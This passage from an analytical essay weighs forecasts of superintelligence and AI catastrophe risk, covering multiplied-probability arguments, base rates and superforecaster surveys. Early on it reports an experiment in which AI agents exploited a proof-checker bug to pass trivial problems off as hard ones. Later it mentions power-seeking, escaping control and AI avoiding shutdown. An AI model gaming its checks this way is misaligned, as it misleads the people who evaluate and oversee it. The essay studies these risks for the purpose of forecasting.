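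Games are a poor guide in other ways. A program can easily play millions of games against itself, and the rules always determine the winner, however far the players have surpassed people. Proving theorems with an automatic checker offers nearly the same conditions, but choosing a research programme or running a hospital does not. Alexander himself notes that AI may improve more easily within the human range, where it has human examples to learn from, than beyond it. He also thinks an AI might beat experts by being extremely strong in some skills while remaining hopeless at others, whereas real genius requires many skills together.

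Training an AI system beyond the human level requires a way to judge answers that no person could have produced. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and describe what can go wrong even in mathematics. In one experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof-checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied it. Several protested, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If developers train a system on scores like these, it may get better at fooling the proof-checker without getting better at mathematics. AI systems can help to find such bugs, as the protesters did, but nobody has shown that they can judge superhuman work reliably in every field. This is a better reason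 than any limit on computing power to doubt that AI will move quickly from expert level to far beyond it, especially in subjects where success is harder to score than in chess.

### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they separate intelligence into capability and power. A system can be very good at tasks without controlling anything. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Getting from development to deployment involves new products, early adopters and finally the reorganisation of whole industries, which takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners at first only replaced their steam engines and gained little. They needed about 40 years to rebuild factories around assembly lines, with new training and labour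 laws.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so evidence about deployment tests their view better than progress in the laboratory does. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or fail unpredictably on any task. A business can use the predictable agent for the tasks it handles, but it would be unwise to leave the unpredictable one unsupervised.

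Other writers also doubt that change will be rapid. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that better capabilities will do less to overcome many barriers to deployment than people assume. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat AGI as if it could magically dissolve human institutions.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra replies that AI could become dangerous before the whole economy adopts it. Replacing every job takes as long as the most cautious profession takes to change, but one early use of AI going badly wrong is enough to cause a disaster. People can also use AI harmfully without regulators' approval. She also worries that companies will at first use AI mostly for their own research, so the rest of the world will see little change until a very capable system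 suddenly emerges.

Narayanan replies to her that the effects outside the companies will be gradual whatever happens inside. But when she described AI companies letting their own systems act as team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move significant sums of money, he agreed that seeing this would substantially change his views. The data from Anthropic don't show AI with that much authority. It does about a quarter of the tasks with only high-level supervision, but people there still manage the research.

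Narayanan also doubts that an AI could be superhuman at running a company, because success means having an edge over competitors, who can use the same AI. Cotra accepts this but points out that executives might then have to follow their AI's advice on everything or go out of business, which would leave them in charge in name only. Narayanan agrees that the world is heading towards this kind of heavy reliance, though over decades, and is not sure that it is a safety risk. They therefore disagree partly about whether people who depend on AI for every decision still control it.

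Narayanan and Kapoor also attach conditions to their view. In their 2025 guide, they acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although they don't expect this to produce superintelligence. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. In September he added that human control could break down in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, and he suggested regulating it. Their confidence thus depends partly on people choosing not to close the loop. This supports a low estimate of risk only to the extent that companies and governments can be expected to make that choice.

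An AI could also be dangerous with much less than unlimited ability. Alexander thinks people would most easily lose their ability to stop an AI if it became extremely persuasive, which could happen before it was superhuman at everything else or widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become better than trained people at this kind of persuasion. Controlled experiments could test that prediction long before anyone builds a superintelligence, at least when the stakes are small.

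Most of these objections concern speed. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to them but argues that they show at most that superintelligence and its effects will come more slowly, more unevenly and on a smaller scale than its believers expect. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. If AI took as long to transform industry as electricity did, the change would be well advanced by the 2060s. Slow adoption alone cannot justify the median date of 2450 that sceptics in one survey gave for AI displacing people as the main force in the world.

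## How multiplying conditions and using base rates produce low probabilities

Someone can think that every step towards advanced AI is fairly likely and still put the overall probability below 1%, because multiplying many probabilities together gives a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a detailed case of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Neither doubted AI in general. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI a roughly 10% to 45% chance by 2043.

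In the contest, "transformative AGI" means AI that already does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and for less than $25 an hour. An AI that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not count, and neither would a cheap one that could only work on a computer.

### The ten conditions

Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold.

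| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
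| AI itself does not cause too long a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The five technical conditions multiply to about 1.1% by 2043. The five possible interruptions leave 38% of that, or 0.4%.

The last column matters more for the rest of the century. With nearly 80 years available, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drop the condition about fast learning, because even an AI that needed 30 years of training could finish in time. They also treat continued growth in chip production as almost certain, and they expect most wars or depressions to cause delays too short to matter by 2100. The same method then gives 41%, about a hundred times their 0.4% estimate for 2043. Sanders later said that his rough guess for 2053 was 3%, and that AGI too expensive or too limited to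 meet the contest's definition was far more likely by 2043 than AGI that met it. Because the 0.4% estimate applies only to 2043, it doesn't support doubts that superintelligence will arrive by 2100.

### How the conditions look in late 2026

**Algorithms.** The 60% estimate was based on four problems that had resisted years of work: walking robots, self-driving cars, reading medical scans, and simulating a roundworm's 302 neurons. The reasoning was that if AI could not yet do these, something fundamental was missing. Since then, AI has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people and completed software tasks that take a person a week. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Robots are still clumsy, and the worm still has not been successfully simulated. The estimate now looks too low for AI that can do computer work, but it is easier to defend for AI that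 can do nearly all work.

**Fast learning.** People learn skilled work through years of trial and feedback. In the essay's example, an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence, improving after each one, any faster than a human chef can. If suitable algorithms and chips arrived only in the late 2030s, AI chemists and lawyers might not finish training until the 2060s or later. One critic replied that thousands of copies could practise at once and pool what they learned, and that people need only tens of hours to learn to operate an unfamiliar machine. Sanders answered that some feedback is slow or expensive however many copies there are, as it is for a swimming instructor or a chief executive.

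Developers have since confirmed the critic's point for tasks that a computer can check. Models practise these tasks on huge numbers of problems in parallel, and a better version appears every few months. Sanders's examples remain valid, so the right figure depends on how much of the economy resembles coding rather than teaching children to swim.

The lowest of the ten probabilities, and the one that now looks least accurate, is that running AGI will cost less than $25 an hour. One study had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single real neuron, and partly for that reason Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. On 2023 chips, that would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost had to fall by a factor of at least 10,000 to 100,000. They expected better chips to provide a factor of 10 to 100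 and left the rest to software. They spread their estimate of the computation AGI would need evenly, from less than a ten-thousandth of the brain's to more than 10,000 times as much. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour had a total probability of 16%.

A critic objected that, by this method, computer vision should need millions of times more computing power than it uses. Sanders replied that the estimate was for the first AGI systems, which would be inefficient, not for the best possible ones. He also granted that a brain estimate 10 to 100 times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of this condition.

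Current AI systems can be compared with human workers more directly. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that takes a researcher a day. At $25 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $200, so the agent is cheaper if a million tokens cost less than $400, and commercial models generally cost far less than that. AI therefore met the cost condition years ago for the jobs it can already do. The jobs it cannot do may require larger models, but the cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold reduction takes a little over eight years.

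The essay estimates that AI would need about 40 million new robots a year to do a tenth of the world's work, with each robot lasting 20,000 hours and costing about $200,000. Robotics has progressed slowly compared with AI for on-screen tasks, and nothing since 2023 gives much reason to raise the 60% probability for this condition.

The 46% for chips and electricity is an average over seven scenarios, which range from AGI needing almost no new factories to AGI needing more than a billion silicon wafers and 10,000 large power plants. The third scenario requires about 200,000 wafers a year and ten one-gigawatt power plants, and the estimate puts the chance of achieving this by the early 2040s at 86%. AI data centres could already draw tens of gigawatts by late 2025. If the industry still makes about 2 million of its most advanced wafers a year, as it did in 2022, AI's 12% share is 240,000 a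 year.

Faster growth raises the average only slightly. Increasing the third scenario to 99% and the fourth, which is ten times larger, from 34% to 80% lifts the average only from 46% to 54%, because the three largest scenarios remain almost impossible. The assumption that AGI has a three-in-seven chance of needing that much hardware keeps the average low. Cheaper AI also makes those scenarios less likely.

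War accounts for much of the risk of interruption. The paper gives a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because China might invade Taiwan. It multiplies this by a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, which gives 30%. No such war has happened, but Taiwan still makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The 30% chance of regulatory delay also looks reasonable now that OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how fast capabilities should advance. Falling share prices make a financial interruption somewhat more plausible than it seemed a year ago.

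Suppose we revise the technical conditions to 85% for algorithms, 75% for fast learning, 70% for running costs, 60% for robots and 60% for chips and power, and keep the original probabilities for interruptions. The product is 6%, which is fifteen times the original 0.4% but still quite low. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how much the original estimate depended on beliefs about technology in 2023 and how much on multiplying many conditions together.

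The estimate also depends on how transformative AGI is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that if a superintelligence could destroy humanity with a single attack, its hourly cost would not matter. They assumed that the judges cared about AI that causes harm by doing ordinary work in bulk. Without the conditions on cheap operation and robots, their numbers give a probability of 4%, and without the condition on chips and power as well, 9%. The risk from AI by a given date could therefore be higher than the probability of transformative AGI by that date.

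### Whether the multiplication is fair

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. The best-known case is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages at which the campaign could fail and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who had survived the first five would have a better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth.

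A simpler example shows how large the error can be. Five independent conditions with a 50% chance each are all met about 3% of the time. Now suppose that progress in AI is easy in half of all possible worlds, where every condition has a 90% chance, and hard in the other half, where every condition has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is

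½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

Meeting the first condition is evidence that progress is easy, so it makes the later ones more likely. If each earlier condition has been met, the second has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the last two about 90% each. Multiplying these figures by the first condition's 50% gives the correct 30%. The multiplication rule is sound, but using 50% for all five conditions gives about 3%, which is almost ten times too low.

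Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this danger and discussed Silver's mistake. They said that their probabilities took earlier successes into account and that, without assuming cheap AGI, for example, they would have put the chance of enough chips and power far below 46%. They also pointed to their 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method could produce high numbers. It can, but that does not show that they conditioned correctly for 2043.

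Some of the estimates probably don't assume that the earlier conditions have been met. Critics noted that the 30% risk from war relied on Taiwan's present dominance in chips, which would weaken in a world that had built enormous numbers of new chip factories. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the figure might be too high. The estimated risk from depression has the same problem. The estimate starts from one depression in 200 years of American history, but a world in which AI is about to do most work cheaply would have an unusual economy, and investors would have strong reasons to keep funding AI through a downturn.

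Another objection is that some of the conditions are ambiguous. One critic asked whether the 60% for algorithms assumed unlimited computing power. If so, slow progress with limited computing power was poor evidence for that figure. Sanders said it assumed realistic amounts of time and computing power. But then the condition overlaps with those on learning speed and running costs, so the slow progress of self-driving cars counts against AI more than once.

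The same critic argued that algorithms, chips and robots can partly make up for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with a worse robot. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only 3% of the time, but if their distributions are symmetrical, their sum will be above average half the time. Where strength in one area compensates for weakness in another, the sum is the better guide. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined hardware and software this way when calculating running costs, but not across the other conditions.

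The list also names five things that could delay AI and none that could speed it up. One reader proposed three that could: a race between countries, breakthroughs by a superhuman but expensive AI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI before the deadline raises the total from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, the total is over 3%. Sanders agreed that these scenarios had not been assigned separate probabilities and that it was very reasonable to do so. An investment boom has since happened, but nobody knows whether it will be enough to bring transformative AGI before the deadline.

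They considered whether AI would speed up its own development, and thought this unlikely to matter before transformative AGI arrived. Steam engines helped to mine the coal that powered steam engines, and computers help to design computer chips, but neither feedback loop led to explosive growth. They also argued that millions of clever people don't work on AI, so the field is short of money rather than talent. If so, human-level AI that cost as much as human workers would change little. Anthropic's recent doubling of its pace is evidence against this view, if METR is right that AI caused most of it.

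Dividing a forecast into steps can still be reasonable. As one defender of the method noted, companies routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the rates at each stage, and these estimates are fairly accurate. But companies can measure each rate among the people who passed the previous stage, while a forecaster of AGI has to imagine that the earlier steps succeeded, and usually underestimates how much that would change the world. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If a forecaster never goes above 95% for a single step, ten steps can't give more than 60% and twenty can't give more than 36%, however good the evidence. The same difficulty affects estimates of the probability of catastrophe, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises.

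### When detail makes a story more convincing

The opposite mistake, overestimating the chance that several conditions will all be met, is at least as common. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because both events can happen only if relations end.

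Added detail can make an outcome easier to picture by supplying a cause. For example, a story in which one company automates its research in a particular year, its model hides its goals and a rival government steals the model may feel more likely than the bare claim that AI will become dangerous. But each added detail lowers the probability of the whole story.

Dividing a forecast into steps corrects this mistake, which is why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend it as a check on intuition. They were surprised by how low their own answer was. But a detailed story can be improbable even when its ending is likely, because many other stories may end the same way. An appendix to their essay unintentionally illustrates this problem. They list twenty possible futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and suggest that a neutral starting point might be 2 in 22, or 9%. They admit that someone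 who listed twenty successes and two failures could start from 91%. A forecaster who has counted the ways to fail should therefore put as much effort into listing the ways to succeed.

### Failed predictions and rare events

Many sceptics reach a low probability from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened, rather than from a list of conditions. They note that predictions of machine superiority have a bad record. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include his prediction in a table of 31 about self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023. Twenty-seven had proved too optimistic, and the other four had not yet come due. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five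 years, or perhaps ten, but seven years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

This record is good evidence that enthusiasts underestimate how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a reliable product. It is weaker evidence that the product will never come, since a prediction that sets too early a date fails even if the event eventually happens. Sceptics also have a bad record. In 1920 the *New York Times* declared that rockets could not work in space because they would have nothing to push against, and it published a correction as astronauts were on their way to the moon. Williams points out that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

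A simple calculation shows how much past failure alone can prove. Suppose that when AI research began in 1956, someone gave AGI a chance of 1 in N of arriving in the first year, and lowered the estimate after every year without it. Under the standard rule for learning from such failures, the chance for the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n). After 70 failed years, the chance that AGI arrives in the 74 years to 2100 is

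74 / (N + 143).

| Chance given to the first year | Chance of AGI by 2100, after 70 years of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 7,257 | 1% |

Someone who reaches 1% from the failures alone must have started out thinking that a year of research had less than one chance in 7,000 of success. The calculation also treats every year alike, although AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1956. If attempts are measured by effort rather than time, most of them have been recent and many more are still to come.

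Williams uses a broader base rate. He writes that crazy things rarely happen, and that people who expect superintelligence within a few years are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence for their forecast, but the base rate depends on the period chosen. Farming and industry transformed human life twice in roughly 10,000 years, which suggests a chance of about 1.5% for another such change by 2100. Counting only the last 300 years, with one industrial revolution, gives about 22%.

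Williams shares this default scepticism and calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts the progress AI has made and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on a mysterious mechanism machines cannot copy. He thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, and accept that AI will help to build better AI, surpass people at more and more tasks, and change society. None of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics must allow that their opponents could be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. His argument also limits how much the base rate can lower probabilities over a century, because a rule against expecting sudden transformations in the next few years counts much less against a gradual one that takes seventy years.

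### Choosing a reference class

A base rate requires a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the one in question. Since nobody has built a superhuman AGI, the choice of class is debatable. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several classes and calculates the risk each implies over fifty years. Most of them describe what happens once something powerful exists, so they help estimate the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, not the chance that superintelligence will arrive.

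| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
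| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average in the first row is more than 1,200 times the average in the last. The averaging method also matters within a single class. For intelligent species, the ordinary average is 6.7%, but the geometric average, which gives extreme values less influence, is 0.5%.

Each class has weaknesses. Humans drove many large animals to extinction, but superhuman AI may be very different from a new species. Unlike asteroids, AI may pursue goals and respond to attempts to stop it, and companies spend a trillion dollars a year building it. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the figure for inventions depends almost entirely on the assumption used to handle a record with no such events. Under the assumption in the table, seven inventions without an extinction would give the next one about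 a 6% chance of causing one, and 80 would give about 0.6%. Someone who counts "weapons" as one invention therefore gets a much higher risk than someone who counts each weapon separately.

Freitas-Groff's starting estimates of the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control are much higher, at 5% to 60%. He concludes that concern about AI does not depend on speculation, but that most reference classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%.

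Critics of this approach call it "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are plainly better than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person relies on. People who worry most about AI tend to think of what humans did to other animals, and people who worry least can think of asteroids. He treats base rates as a starting point before considering specific evidence, not a substitute for it.

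### Doubt about the model itself

A calculation that yields 0.4% justifies a credence of 0.4% only if the calculation is right. Let c be a person's confidence in it. Their overall credence is then

c × (the model's answer) + (1 − c) × (their answer if the model is wrong).

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of the model behind the 0.4% estimate, and would otherwise give transformative AGI a 20% chance by 2043, which is well within the range of the contest judges' estimates. The reader's credence should then be 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. To stay below 1%, the reader would have to be about 97% sure of the model.

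Errors in a very low estimate do not cancel out, because 0.4% can be too high by at most 0.4 percentage points but could be too low by 10 or 20. When one reader suggested giving the figure a margin of error, Sanders answered that a probability already expresses uncertainty. He is right that a single number can include every doubt, but multiplying ten best guesses does this properly only if their errors are unrelated. If two people are too pessimistic about AI in general, they will probably be too pessimistic at several steps, so averaging over how wrong they might be gives a higher probability than multiplying their best guesses.

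Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give a reason to move towards extreme probabilities. Suppose that ten advisers each tell a president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. If they have all seen the same report, the president should believe 70%. But if they have separate evidence, such as satellite pictures, intercepted messages and an informant, the president should be more confident than any of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that moving group forecasts towards 0% or 100% made them more accurate. This works only to the extent that the forecasters know different things. Writers on AGI mostly read the same papers and look at the same benchmarks, so ten sceptical essays provide much less evidence than ten independent reports would.

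A tiny probability can be justified even when there is some doubt about the model behind it. A lottery player can be almost certain of losing, because the rules fix the odds and many draws have confirmed them. Forecasts of technology seven decades ahead have no comparable record.

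## What low estimates of AI catastrophe rest on

Few people who publish a low estimate of AI risk also publish the probabilities behind it. Since 2022, however, several groups of forecasters have estimated both how capable AI will become and how dangerous it will be. Their answers help show whether low estimates come mainly from doubt about superintelligence or from an expectation that very capable AI will do little harm.

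### Forecasters who expected powerful AI and little danger

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated AI's short-term progress, also estimated the risk from AI by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the median estimates.

| AI causes, by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
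| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe about six times as high as the superforecasters did, and the probability of extinction about eight times as high. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and only slightly about whether a catastrophe would then kill everyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then looked for the source of the disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought 22 people together for eight weeks. Eleven were "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. The two sides debated online and in one-to-one video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before looking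 for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse so severe that for at least a million years the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people are alive. This narrow definition excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but most people live on. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

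The final medians differ by a factor of about 167. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, this number doesn't show how common either view is. Final estimates also varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned.

Doubt about human-level AI cannot explain the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. The median sceptic put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If it were certain to arrive, the sceptics' estimate would rise only to about 0.13% (0.12 / 0.90), and the concerned group's to about 23%. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but no plausible correction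 would close the gap.

### From powerful AI to superintelligence

Powerful AI in this sense need not be superintelligent, because a system that did only slightly better than people in nearly every kind of work would qualify. The organisers did not ask when superintelligence would arrive, and their closest question was when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

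The answer to that question depends on both how capable AI becomes and how much power it holds. A sceptic might answer 2450 because they expect AI to take centuries to move far beyond human experts, or because they expect people to keep control of superintelligent systems for centuries. The institute listed the sceptics' expectations for superintelligence among the questions it still wanted to answer.

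The missing forecast matters a great deal. Suppose that a sceptic thinks displacement is equally likely in every year and reaches a 50% chance in 2450. The chance by 2100 is then

1 − 0.5^(77/427) ≈ 12%.

If all of the sceptic's 0.12% risk comes from futures in which AI displaces people, the chance of existential catastrophe in those futures is about 1%. A sceptic who became certain of displacement this century would therefore raise their estimate about eightfold, to roughly a twentieth of the concerned group's 20%. On these assumptions, most of the disagreement is about what happens after displacement.

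But a different sceptic could answer 2450 and put a 1% chance on displacement by 2100, with most of the probability in later centuries. The same total would then imply a 12% chance of catastrophe given displacement, which is close to what the concerned group believes. This sceptic's total would be low mainly because of doubt about displacement. The published medians are equally consistent with both sceptics.

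The reasons sceptics gave partly explain their low estimates. The sceptics argued that a catastrophe would require many things to go wrong within a few decades, and that even an AI that killed billions would struggle to reach people in remote places. They saw little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and expected engineers and governments to deal with dangers as they appeared. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. Some also doubted AI's abilities. One thought AGI was much harder than experts believed, and another saw no clear path to it from current models. Others granted that AI would do most cognitive work, but thought that it would also need strong physical abilities to do great damage, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

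Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far exceed people in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the first involves doubts about building superintelligence.

Participants' other forecasts suggest how much the difficulty of killing everyone matters. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. That is a 32-fold gap, compared with 167-fold for existential catastrophe, so its stricter definition accounts for a factor of about five. The time limit matters too. The groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very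 unhappy. The sceptics spread that probability fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to either group. The most useful question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. Sceptics cared more about demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than about test scores, which suggests that doubt about capability was not the main basis for their estimates. But none of the listed events amounted to the arrival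 of superintelligence, so their answers do not show how they would react to that.

All of these forecasts date from the spring of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, and some have probably changed since. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

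### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's argument for danger from AI allows a more direct test, because it gives a separate probability for each of its six premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument and give their own probabilities. All the premises concern the period to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column gives the factor by which the product of the superforecasters' probabilities would change if they adopted Carlsmith's figure for that premise alone.

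| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Change in product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% | × 0.81 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% | × 0.89 |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% | × 0.69 |
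| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | × 2.6 |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | × 8 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | × 2.4 |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **0.21%** | **× 25** |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that advanced AI would arrive, that people would want it and that it would be hard to make safe. Their overall estimate is lower only because of the last three premises. If they had been certain that advanced AI would arrive, their estimate would have risen from 0.21% to 0.26%. If they had instead used Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment, it would have risen eightfold, from 0.21% to 1.7%.

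The superforecasters' reported total was 1%, however, about five times the product of their answers. Nobody need have made a mistake in arithmetic for this to happen, because a group's typical answers to each step do not generally multiply to its typical total. Here is an invented example with two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
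| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **10%** | **9%** |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 1%, but the median estimate for both together is 9%. Multiplying average estimates for each step can also give a different result from averaging each person's total. If one person gives both steps 10% and another gives both 90%, each step averages 50%, and the product is 25%. Their totals are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. People may also state a total that differs from the product of their own steps, because they judge the whole scenario separately.

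The gap makes the product a poor estimate of what the superforecasters believed, but it hardly affects the comparison between premises. A step with a probability of 80% can explain little of why a total is as low as 1%.

These superforecasters may still have had doubts about superintelligence. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI to outperform the best people only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, rather than at nearly everything. Someone who expected such systems but thought they would never be clever enough to overpower governments would express that doubt in the figure for disempowerment. The 5% may therefore include some doubt about superintelligence, as well as confidence that people would notice the danger and stop it.

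Another pair of questions in the same project shows how much the wording matters. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, half the probability they had given Carlsmith's kind of advanced AI by the same date. If AGI did arrive by 2070, they put the chance that it would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%, which makes the overall risk 2.4%. Certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise this risk by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.25 for Carlsmith's kind of AI. But the beliefs behind the 6% estimate still matter more, because they reduce the risk by a factor of almost 17.

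Carlsmith did not change his mind much after reading the reviews. He found most of the arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where their record is much less established.

### Slow and rapid progress

Both 2023 projects are old by AI standards. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters roughly monthly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

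The superforecasters also gave 80%. If most of the panel does come to agree that AGI exists, the median superforecaster expects this to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but the two groups' forecasts for AGI are now almost the same. They also gave similar chances of a more extreme change, in which the impact of AI is comparable to the rise of humans by 2040. The experts' average was 11% and the superforecasters' was 8.5%.

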